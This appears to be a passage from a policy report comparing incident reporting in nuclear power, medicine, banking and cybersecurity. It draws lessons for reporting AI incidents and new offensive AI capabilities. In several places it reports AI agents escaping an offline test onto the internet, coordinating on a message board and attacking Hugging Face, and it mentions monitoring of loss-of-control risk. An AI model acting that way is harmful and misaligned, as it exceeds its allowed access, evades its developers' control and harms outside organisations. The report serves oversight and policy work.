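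The written report is due within 60 days. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires it to include a narrative that an engineer from another plant could follow, the cause of each failure "if known", any human errors, earlier similar events at the plant, and what the company will do to prevent a repeat. According to the Federal Register, companies that commented on a proposed rule change named these reports among their primary sources of operating experience.

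The NRC's analysts also use these reports to estimate how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. They call an event a precursor if the probability of core damage, given what had already gone wrong, was at least one in a million. Suppose a fault leaves a plant relying on two independent backups, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so the event just qualifies. The NRC can use this method to rank events that hurt nobody and to notice if several plants have problems that could lead to the same kind of accident.

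Nuclear companies' reports are less confidential than pilots' reports. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes event notices daily. A company's main protection is leniency. The NRC usually does not issue a formal citation for a minor violation that the company found and fixed itself.

The system produces a manageable number of reports. The NRC estimates that reactors and other licence holders send 563 event notifications a year, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises government notices. The industry thinks this is too many, and in 2018 its trade association petitioned the NRC to abolish all non-emergency notices. The NRC proposed to drop those that are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action or duplicate other records. It estimated net savings of about $8 million over the 1,431 years of operation that all reactors combined have left, or less than $6,000 per reactor per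 year. NRC staff warned that dropping some of the notices could leave the agency less aware of significant events. The proposal has since become part of a wider overhaul of reactor rules, which the agency planned to finish in November 2026, according to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026).

### Medicines and medical devices

A drug company must report a serious and unexpected side effect even if it doubts that its drug was responsible. Under American rules, a report is not an admission that the product caused harm, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not disclose the names of patients or of the people who file reports. Most American doctors have no duty to report side effects, so companies and regulators depend heavily on voluntary reports.

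Most drug side effects are never reported to the authorities. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reports with the number of cases researchers found by other means, such as checking patients' records. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported. The rate was not always much lower for serious reactions, with a median of 95% in several hospital studies.

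In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals, and not only manufacturers, to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices.

*Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (López-González, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) found that doctors often thought only severe reactions were worth reporting, or feared looking foolish if they reported a suspicion. Staff at an AI laboratory who see an agent doing something odd may well feel the same way.

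Regulators can still learn a lot from incomplete reporting by comparing drugs. Suppose 20 of the 400 reports about one drug (5%) mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs. This ratio of five suggests that the drug is worth investigating. If doctors fail to report 94% of every kind of reaction, the ratio stays about the same, but it can mislead if publicity makes them report one drug more often.

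In 1999, American health officials suspended a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of a rare bowel blockage in infants. Later studies confirmed the link and put the risk at about one in 10,000. The officials could act on so few reports because they knew roughly how often the blockage occurs in unvaccinated infants. Nobody has a similar baseline for AI agents that break into computers, and developers often replace a model within months.

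### Banking

Banks report far more readily than doctors do, and may report too much. An American bank must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, when it suspects that a customer is laundering money or committing another crime. The law protects the bank from lawsuits by the customer over the report and forbids the bank to tell the customer about it. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

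A bank can face an enormous fine for failing to report a suspicious transaction, but reporting an innocent customer usually takes only some staff time. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) models how banks respond. As fines for missed reports rise, banks report transactions they find less and less suspicious, until the authorities can't pick out the important ones and more reports can mean less information. Takáts found American data consistent with this, and suggested lowering fines and even charging banks a fee for each report.

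The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million automatic alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. The banks had an interest in showing that this work was wasteful, and the figure misses cases in which investigators searched FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office (2020) surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72% had used banks' reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018.

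Banks probably do over-report, but that doesn't make the system useless. A searchable database can tolerate many weak reports because a detective looks up one name and ignores the rest, but an early warning system can't, because somebody has to read each report when it arrives. Banks' caution also comes partly from the paperwork involved in deciding whether to file. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they don't have to document every decision not to file.

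### Cyber breaches

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) still lacks a final rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, according to Mascellino. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to CISA.

Under CIRCIA, an organisation must report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, a trigger that is easy to observe. The Act exempts reports from public-records law and limits how regulators can use them to punish the organisation that reports. CISA can subpoena an organisation that does not report.

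Much of the delay is over how many organisations the rule covers, which was more than 300,000 in the 2024 proposal. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope and better alignment with other federal rules, and CISA held more public meetings in June 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). CISA also needs people to handle the reports, and that month it was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026).

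The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health care, requires organisations to report incidents in stages. Within the first 24 hours, an organisation only has to warn the authorities and say whether it suspects a crime or effects in other countries. Within 72 hours, it must add a first assessment of the severity, and its final report covers the likely cause and the remedies. The incident-response team that receives the warning should reply within 24 hours where possible, with advice if the organisation wants it. The offer of advice gives organisations some reason to report besides fear of a fine. Reporting does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. Organisations can also report near misses voluntarily.

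There is little evidence yet on whether NIS2 reduces harm. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission was still pursuing 19 that had not fully done so.

The SEC's rule, adopted in 2023, has a different purpose: to inform investors. A company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and may not delay that decision unreasonably. The weakness of this trigger is that it depends on judgement, and in practice companies erred in both directions. Some disclosed incidents under the new rule while saying that they were not material or that they had not yet decided. In May 2024 an SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked companies to disclose such incidents under a different heading.

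Public disclosure can also help attackers. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to disclose the gang's attack. American banking associations cited this kind of extortion in May 2025 when they petitioned the SEC to withdraw the requirement. The US Attorney General can delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety, but not merely because a company is still repairing its systems.

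Laws that require companies to notify people whose data has leaked are older and have been studied for longer. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states, which adopted these laws at different times, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The benefit is modest, perhaps because people are notified only after their data has leaked and many do nothing about it.

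Companies also seem to hide the most serious attacks. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a disclosed attack was discovered and by about 3.6% in the month a withheld one was. Investors' anger at the concealment may explain some of the difference, but the result fits the view that companies withhold the more damaging news unless they expect others to find out. OpenAI's different handling of the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach follows a similar pattern.

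### What would carry over to AI?

The case for observable triggers is fairly strong. For nuclear plants and ransom payments, the reporting deadline can run from an observable event. Under the SEC's rule it runs from a company's conclusion about the event, which has caused considerable trouble. An AI developer might have to report that an agent reached the internet from a test that was meant to be offline, or used a password that nobody had given it. The developer could report either without deciding whether the model had deceived anyone.

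A reactor's operating limits come from decades of engineering, while AI developers have no agreed list of normal limits. A list of reporting triggers for AI would therefore need frequent revision. It would also depend on the tamper-resistant logs that the federal agencies recommend, because an AI system, unlike a reactor's instruments, might try to mislead its operators.

A short first notice followed by a full report depends much less on the technology. Nuclear power rules, NIS2 and the EU's code of practice for AI models all separate the facts that authorities need immediately from the explanation that takes weeks. No study has isolated how much this arrangement helps, so the argument for it is mostly practical. Companies have little reason to delay a first notice if it can be short and they can retract it later.

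The full report may be harder to write for an AI incident because the cause may be harder to find. Engineers can usually take apart a stuck valve to find out why it stuck, but researchers may read thousands of an agent's messages and still disagree about why it broke into a company. The nuclear rule requires the cause only "if known", and in many AI incidents the developer probably wouldn't know it. A strict deadline for naming the cause could encourage developers to settle on a convenient explanation, such as a badly secured test, before anyone has ruled out a problem with the model.

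Aviation shows that protecting people who report near misses can produce a great many reports, but its Aviation Safety Reporting System would be difficult to copy for AI. The system has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, so NASA can hide a pilot's identity by deleting a few details. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an account of 1,200 agents sharing a message board would point to OpenAI even with every name removed. Pilots also fly the same approaches in similar aircraft, so other crews can learn a lot from one crew's mistake, while a lesson about one AI model may not apply to its successor.

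The nuclear industry's compulsory reporting of near misses may suit AI better, because in both industries a few large companies have technical staff and detailed logs. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and requiring independent investigations of the serious ones. But there is no way yet to calculate how close an AI near miss came to causing harm. The NRC can do this for reactors by multiplying the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody knows the probability that agents sharing a message board will attack a company. Regulators would have to rank AI near misses by judgement, at least until they had seen many more of them.

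These systems work only if qualified people read the reports. NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, who can recognise the one report in 600 that needs an urgent warning. But Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997 while reports reached record levels. Experts who can interpret an AI agent's logs are scarcer than retired pilots, and many work for the companies that would be reporting. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, expected governments to need significant time and talent to build this expertise. If a legislature imposed a broad reporting duty before the government hired such experts, the government could receive as many reports as FinCEN does and have nobody able to sort them.

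The medical studies also show the risk of relying on what companies choose to report. Researchers could measure the missing 94% only because patients' records existed separately from the reports. An AI regulator could make a similar estimate by having independent experts read a random sample of each developer's test logs and count the unreported incidents.

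## Should developers report new offensive capabilities as soon as they find them?

Before a legislature decides how quickly developers should report an offensive capability, it has to decide what counts as finding one. A nuclear plant's reporting deadline can start when a valve sticks, but an offensive capability rarely appears at such a clear moment. A model gets better at hacking over weeks of training, and its developer learns this from a series of tests, some of which turn out to be wrong.

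### What could "real time" mean?

Real-time reporting could mean a continuous feed of test results, a notice within a day of a defined finding, or just a warning before the model goes on sale. The main alternative is a periodic report. The table shows when an authority would have learned about OpenAI's Astra under each approach. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra did.

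| Arrangement | What the authority receives | When it would have heard about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous feed | Test results as they come in, perhaps during training | Before 6 August |
| One-day notice | A short notice once a test meets a written definition | 7 August if a suspicion was enough, or 2 September if not |
| Notice before release | An assessment of the finished model | Before the release, which came weeks after 6 August |
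| Periodic report | A summary of everything since the last report | 30 September, with a report at the end of each quarter |

OpenAI told the public on 7 August, although no law required it to. A one-day deadline would have helped only if it had run from an earlier point, such as when Astra first built a working attack on a well-defended browser. A company that decides for itself when it has found a new capability can meet a one-day deadline and still report weeks after its first good evidence.

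Kolt and colleagues left this question open in 2024. They suggested that developers could be required to report by a set date, such as a certain number of days before release, or when a model reaches a capability threshold, which might be harder to define. They also asked whether developers should report to governments on a different schedule than to rival developers.

A rule based on changes in capability could make it fairly clear when the reporting deadline starts. For example, it could require developers to give notice within a day of a second test run confirming that a model had at least doubled the score of the last model they reported. Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, exploited 20 of 40 unpublished flaws, while its predecessor exploited four, so its deadline would start once a second run confirmed the increase.

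A reporting deadline would run from the discovery of a capability, which may come long after the capability appears. If a developer tests its models every 90 days and a new capability is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, it will have existed for 45 days on average before a test finds it. A report due within one day of discovery would then arrive about 46 days after the capability appeared. The frequency of testing may therefore matter as much as the speed of reporting.

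### How would an early warning system work?

The fullest proposal is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which Joe O'Brien and five colleagues published in June 2024 after interviewing 66 experts.

The process starts with a finder, who could be a developer's own tester, a contractor such as METR, a government evaluator or an independent researcher. Developers would have a legal duty to report, and other finders could report voluntarily. A report would cover all the developer's tests for dual-use capabilities, their results, the safeguards in place or planned, and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which defenders do not need and thieves could use to build a competing model.

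The finder would send the report to a coordinator, which would act as the central clearing house. O'Brien's team wanted Congress to put the coordinator inside the US government, with 15 staff and about $8 million a year. They listed several possible hosts, including CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. In a shorter memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (2024), Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee chose the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, partly because it was already receiving reports under President Biden's order.

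The coordinator's staff would then sort the reports by urgency and type. The team suggested adapting a method that CISA uses to sort software flaws by what people should do about them, from keeping track of a flaw to acting at once. The team preferred this to a well-known system that scores flaws out of 10, because a technical severity score doesn't always help people decide what to do.

A serious report would go to a working group for that kind of danger. CISA is the tentative choice to lead the group for cyber offence, which would include officials from the energy and treasury departments. The whole group would get the report at once, and its members would already know whom to work with. If a threat could kill hundreds of people, the president and the National Security Council would take over.

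Finally, defenders would act on the warning. Officials could check whether the power grid's computers need stronger security, test similar models to see whether the capability is already widespread, or warn allied governments. The developer could protect the model better against theft and help defenders use it to find flaws. Cloud companies could refuse to host the model.

O'Brien's team illustrated this with a hypothetical case. Partway through training, a developer discovers that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure, and it tells the coordinator. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find and fix flaws in several industries. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with very little effect.

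The proposal sets no deadline for reporting. The team recommended that a law include one, and pointed to the 72-hour deadline in the 2022 law on critical infrastructure and the one-hour deadline that federal agencies had for reporting incidents to CISA.

A warning of this kind can help only if attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. Astra was public knowledge after OpenAI's announcement on 7 August, so defenders depended entirely on OpenAI's ability to keep the model away from attackers.

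Kraprayoon and colleagues described the first version of their system as a "fire alarm" for large, sudden jumps in capability. Several of the experts interviewed for the longer proposal had warned that many small improvements could add up to a serious danger without setting off the alarm. The team saw no immediate concern from existing models in 2024, but they expected to add continuous monitoring once there was firmer evidence that models could threaten national security. Astra and its predecessors probably now provide that evidence.

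### What has happened to the proposal since 2024?

The reporting duty in Biden's order ended in January 2025, and Congress has not appointed a coordinator. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds were still urging the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

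Gold Eagle, the federal government's AI clearing house, handles software vulnerabilities rather than reports of new offensive capabilities. The White House launched it in July 2026 under an executive order that President Trump had signed in June. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* explains that it coordinates the search for vulnerabilities, confirms them, and helps set priorities for fixing them. It cannot order a company to fix anything. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not yet specified who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises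 were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

The Gold Eagle clearing house could carry out the last part of O'Brien's plan. Once officials know that a model can break into mail servers, Gold Eagle could help get the resulting fixes to the people who need them. But no developer has to tell Gold Eagle that such a model exists.

The June order also provides for an official test of cyber capability. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes a classified benchmarking process, after which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". O'Brien's team had complained that nobody agreed on which capabilities were dangerous, and a government threshold partly addresses that. However, developers take part voluntarily, and a classified threshold does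 little to help a company decide whether it has anything to report.

CISA has a smaller role than O'Brien's team imagined. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is part of Gold Eagle but had no visible role in the White House's new Super Intelligence Force.

The hypothetical case also looks optimistic now, because it gave defenders a year, while the AI Security Institute's estimate for open-weight models was about five months. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* covers only American companies, so it would give no notice of a foreign open-weight model.

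Anthropic itself decided which defenders got early access to Mythos Preview. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, object that no single company knows all the software that phone networks, power grids and banks rely on, so private choices may leave whole industries unprotected. They want public rules on who gets early access and in what order. Comcast probably wants early access too, but the objection is reasonable. Officials who received a capability report would at least know that there were decisions to make about access.

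### How much time would early reports save?

The main argument for early reports is that they give defenders more time. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers gain a capability 60 days after a developer discovers it. If the developer reports it within one day, defenders have at least 59 days. If the developer instead reports every 90 days, and the discovery is equally likely to come at any point in that period, defenders have 20 days on average. A third of the time, the discovery comes in the first 30 days of the period, and attackers gain the capability before defenders receive the report. In the other cases, defenders have between 0 and 60 days, or 30 on average.

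Twenty days is very little time to find and fix software flaws. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, and a capability report doesn't identify any flaws, so somebody still has to find them first.

The answer changes a lot if attackers are slower. If they needed 150 days, a one-day notice would leave 149 days, while quarterly reports would leave 105 on average and never fewer than 60. That average is about 70% of the time a one-day notice gives, compared with about 34% in the first case. Attackers' true delay could be even longer, because the AI Security Institute counted from a closed model's release, and the developer had presumably found the capability earlier. The delay could also be close to zero if somebody stole the model.

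### Harm before release, and a surprised government

An internal model can do damage before its developer has any reason to file a pre-release report. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that staff could misuse such a model, the model could act against its developer's wishes, and thieves could steal it even if the developer only stored it. The attack on Hugging Face is an example, since one of the models involved was unreleased.

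It is less clear that a capability report would have prevented that attack. OpenAI was running the test to measure hacking skill, and its staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks earlier. The company already had the most important information and did not act on it. But an official who knew that a strong hacking model was running without its usual safeguards could have asked how OpenAI was containing it, which might have drawn more senior attention to the warnings.

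Supporters of early reporting can also point to how quickly American policy changed in 2026. Mondaq attributes the June order to the arrival of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious vulnerabilities on their own. The administration had resisted AI rules until then, so officials seem to have been unprepared.

Lack of notice was probably only part of the problem. OpenAI briefed federal and state officials about a new cyber model in April, and Anthropic publicly announced Mythos Preview the same month. The government still had to design a process for testing such models and decide who would run it. This supports O'Brien's case for setting up a coordinator and working groups in advance more than any particular deadline.

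### Would early findings be reliable enough?

A developer's first result can be wrong because of problems that can affect any hacking test, such as leaked answers or a mistake in the set-up. OpenAI took almost four weeks to confirm that Astra had Critical capability after being unable to rule it out.

Nuclear plants deal with a similar problem by reporting quickly and retracting any report that proves wrong. An AI developer could mark a notice as provisional and say what further tests it was running. This would work well if only expert evaluators received the notice, but less well if it went straight to thousands of power companies and hospitals, which might spend money preparing for a capability that turned out not to exist. Waiting for a second test run would also prevent many mistaken reports, though it would delay notices by a few days.

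### Would officials drown in reports?

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* cites the CyberTipline, the American hotline for online child sexual abuse, as an example of the problems over-reporting can cause. The hotline has had trouble managing the reports it receives.

As an illustration, suppose developers get 100 surprising test results in a year, five of which show new capabilities, and screen them before reporting to a clearing house. If the screen catches 90% of the new capabilities, it will pass on 4.5 of them on average. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 95 results, it will add 9.5 false alarms. The clearing house would then get about 14 reports, and about a third of them would show new capabilities.

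A small office could easily handle 14 reports a year, even if most were false alarms. But a very short deadline might make the screening worse. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the ordinary results instead of 10%, the clearing house would get 33 reports, and only about one in seven would matter. The office could still handle that many, but a power company that had already prepared for six false alarms might well ignore a real warning.

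O'Brien's team expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies that tested their models roughly every quarter. Even at 1,000, each of the 15 staff would handle about 67 reports a year, or slightly more than one a week. The team also suggested giving trusted finders an electronic signature that would move their reports to the front of the queue. The clearing house therefore seems unlikely to be overwhelmed as long as the duty covers only a few developers and a narrow set of findings. Overload becomes much more likely if anyone can report on any model, or if the clearing house also receives incident reports.

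### Would developers test less?

A duty to report what tests find can discourage thorough testing, as Kolt and colleagues warned in 2024. Requiring developers to report early could make this worse, because a surprising result would immediately create legal work.

The minimum testing requirements that Arnold and Llerena propose seem like the right remedy, but they are incomplete. A law can require a developer to run a test, but it's much harder to make the developer try its best to bring out everything the model can do. Outside evaluators with access to the model could repeat some tests, and officials could compare the results.

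Periodic reports make omissions easier to spot. If every quarterly report must cover the same list of tests, officials can see when one is missing. If companies must report only when they find something, officials can't tell whether a company that reports nothing found nothing or didn't look.

### Could a leaked report help attackers?

A leaked report could point thieves to a valuable model and encourage rivals to build one like it. AI companies told O'Brien's team that they also worried about losing trade secrets through poor security at other organizations. The earlier a developer reports a capability, the longer the report has to stay secret and the more chances it has to leak.

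Part of the answer is to put very little in the first notice, since defenders can prepare for an attack without knowing exactly how it works. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could share information about dangerous capabilities with only some government bodies. The first notice to defenders could also omit the developer's name, although many recipients would guess it because there are so few frontier developers.

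A report may help attackers less than it first appears, because companies often announce their new models' hacking skills themselves. The evidence behind the claim is more dangerous, particularly working attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed. Developers could keep that evidence on their own premises and let official testers examine it there.

### Who would pay, and who would do the work?

The clearing house itself would be cheap. O'Brien budgets $8 million a year for it, including $6 million for staff. That comes to $8,000 per report if it receives 1,000 reports a year, or $80,000 per report if it receives 100.

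The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Kraprayoon and colleagues had anticipated this complaint, arguing that a reporting duty would fall on a few large companies that could afford it and would not restrict what those companies could do. They proposed applying it to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that could be raised or lowered. Frontier developers already run tests for their own purposes, so the additional cost would be mostly paperwork and legal advice.

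People who have to respond to a warning may face much larger bills. The Comcast employees point out that when AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, infrastructure operators have to pay for repairs sooner. They also argue that releasing capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them raises costs downstream. They would phase in access, and note that governments have sometimes paid for large repairs after vulnerability disclosures. An early capability report mostly brings forward the cost of fixing flaws that already exist, which is usually better than paying for repairs after an attack. A hospital with a fixed budget could still struggle to find the money.

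In the first few days after a surprising result, the engineers who understand it are probably the same people who need to check it, secure the model and decide whether to continue training. Writing a long report would take them away from that work. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a law could require only a simple notice at first, and a thorough report later, when fast reporting would interfere with the response to an incident. The same arrangement would suit reports of new capabilities. O'Brien's team wanted developers to prepare response plans for each type of dangerous capability, so that staff would already know whom to call when they found one.

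### The case for regular reports

Arnold and Llerena doubt that fast reporting is usually necessary. They think a few of the most severe incidents need a rapid response, from the police for example, but many others, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, can wait. Companies could then concentrate on containing the damage and report properly afterwards. Arnold and Llerena find periodic reports increasingly attractive as models used inside companies become more important.

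Their argument about timing mainly concerns incidents and applies only partly to capabilities. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack after it was over, so a government could take a few weeks to study it without losing much. A capability report, however, loses value every day as other developers catch up. Their view fits a capability that continues a known trend, but is less convincing for a sudden jump that gives defenders a few weeks to prepare.

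METR prefers regular reports for a related reason. According to Arnold and Llerena's summary, it argues that periodic reporting saves time and removes the temptation to rush an assessment just before release. That is a good objection to reports tied to release, such as the one in the EU's code, but a weaker objection to a short notice about one confirmed result.

METR has also tried the periodic approach. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced plans for regular assessments of whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first exercise, in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then recommended that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from companies' own use of AI. A second exercise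 ran from August to October, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

These assessments can show how a company's models, monitoring and security work together, which a notice about a single test result cannot. Their weakness is that serious incidents can happen between them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents began using a message board, escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face between the first exercise and the second. METR's first report had predicted that agents would soon become substantially better at operating outside their developers' control. Periodic reports can therefore give some warning of a trend, but not of when it will lead to an incident.

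In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, calls for a weekly council of AI companies' technical leaders and senior intelligence and security officials. The council would look at incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities together, including those of foreign and open-weight models. It would then send a classified assessment to one White House official with the authority to order more tests or an emergency response. Easterly argues that this would need no new agency or law.

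A weekly meeting would delay reports by at most six days compared with a one-day notice, and attendees could ask questions. But rival companies would hear about each other's models, and without a law they could choose what to disclose.

### When does each timing work best?

A one-day notice is most useful when a repeated test shows a large jump, attackers are likely to catch up within a few months, and defenders can use the extra weeks, for example to find and fix flaws in common mail servers. Defenders will gain much less from hearing early if they have no access to a strong model and no staff to write fixes.

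A quarterly report is probably enough for steady improvements and for skills that several available models already have. Regular reports also suit questions that take weeks to answer, such as whether a company can contain its own agents. The usefulness of these reports depends heavily on attackers being well behind developers.

Requiring developers to report new offensive capabilities before release works when most of the danger comes from customers, because an outsider can easily check whether the developer met the deadline. The report needs to arrive early enough for defenders to act, and four days before release is too late. The rule offers no protection against a model that its developer keeps for its own use.

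Continuous reporting would make sense if dangerous capabilities could appear and spread between quarterly reports, or if training a model had itself become risky. Officials would need the expertise to interpret raw results and the security to protect them, and few governments have both. An official evaluator working inside the company could learn much of the same information without the company constantly sending secrets to the government.

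A law could also combine a one-day notice for large jumps with a quarterly report on everything else. With the more careful screen in the second calculation, officials would get 14 urgent notices a year and read about the other 86 results in the quarterly reports. The screen would miss a truly new capability about once every two years, but officials could still notice it in the quarterly report.

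## Who should receive reports, and what protects those who make them?

A fast report achieves little if it goes to people who can't understand it or pass it on. A good recipient could judge a claim about hacking, would act on unwelcome news, and would gain nothing by keeping it secret. No existing body fully meets these criteria. The best recipient may also depend on the kind of report, since a capability report should go to somebody who can repeat the test, and an incident report to somebody who can reach the victim and others whose systems have the same flaw.

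| Recipient | Expertise | Independence | Power to act | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State emergency office | Little on AI | Separate from developers and federal politics | Can pass incident reports on | Nobody uses the reports |
| NIST's AI centre | Strong, but a small budget | Close to the White House | None over companies | Officials soften its findings |
| CISA, the cyber defence agency | Strong on defence | Part of Homeland Security | Can warn infrastructure operators | Its store of reports attracts thieves |
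| NSA, an intelligence agency | Strongest on hacking | Part of the Defense Department | Can test models that developers volunteer | It uses what it learns for its own hacking |
| EU AI Office | A small specialist unit | Separate from American politics | Fines, restrictions and recalls | Defenders outside the EU hear nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members' own experts | Developers run it | None | Members protect one another |
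| Proposed fusion centre | Experts from government and companies | Both would govern it | Warnings only | Secrecy keeps warnings from defenders |

### Civilian offices

California's AI incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They expect the federal government to lead whenever national security is at stake, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos. They therefore find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal models.

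NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the natural choice for a federal tester. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could now mute the centre's findings to please the industry, though others hope that the president's attention will bring more money. A power company would find the centre's warnings more useful if it knew that nobody had edited them.

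CISA already works with the companies that run power grids and hospitals. Experts cited in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) said that the Super Intelligence Force could have trouble working with those companies because it had left CISA out. CISA's role in the Gold Eagle clearing house has also narrowed. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that in August the agency recast the programme as a way to sort and deduplicate reports of software flaws before they enter an existing platform.

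Congress has not settled on a recipient either. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, as Faegre Drinker describes it, a company that shut down a model or cut off its users would have 15 days to report this to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would instead require the NSA to review models and would penalize companies that refused.

### An agency that also hacks

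The NSA probably has the best people for judging whether a model can break into a well-defended network. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has reasons to keep what it learns secret. If a report's evidence included working attacks, the NSA could add them to its own tools, or argue in the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process against disclosing the flaws they exploit.

A less obvious danger is that an agency could do harm without stealing anything, by delaying its warning to defenders. Suppose a developer reports to the NSA that its model can find flaws in most mail servers, and the NSA is using some of those flaws to read a foreign ministry's email. A prompt warning would lead defenders to search for the flaws and fix them, which would end the NSA's access. Outsiders would have trouble noticing a delay, and developers who suspected one might report less.

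Nobody has publicly shown that an American agency has misused an AI developer's report in this way. Excluding the NSA entirely would lose its expertise, and the agency could still learn much of the same information, since it tests models under the June order and could presumably use them after release. There is a stronger case against making the NSA the only recipient or letting it decide when others are told.

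The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share details of cyberattacks, reflects a similar worry. It put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of the government's channel for receiving those details, and let the president designate another agency, other than the Defense Department or the NSA, to run an additional channel. But Homeland Security must forward what it receives to several departments, including Defense, so the Act controls who collects the information much more than who reads it.

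*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where security-cleared experts from companies and government would combine their knowledge of threats. Companies would supply suspicious patterns of use, evidence of foreign targeting and findings about their models' capabilities, but no identifiable user logs. In return, they would receive classified intelligence, which would give them a reason to take part besides fear of punishment. The centre would have no role in foreign intelligence collection or domestic law enforcement, and firewalls would stop officials from using its data to punish companies.

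These firewalls would be hard to maintain. Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which is itself part of the intelligence community, and the fusion centre would need that community's computers and buildings. The people in charge may also have several jobs. Jay Clayton, for example, directs national intelligence and chairs the Super Intelligence Force. In November he was also due to run the White House cyber office temporarily (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Hersman would start with biological risks anyway, because information-sharing channels for cyber threats are already more developed.

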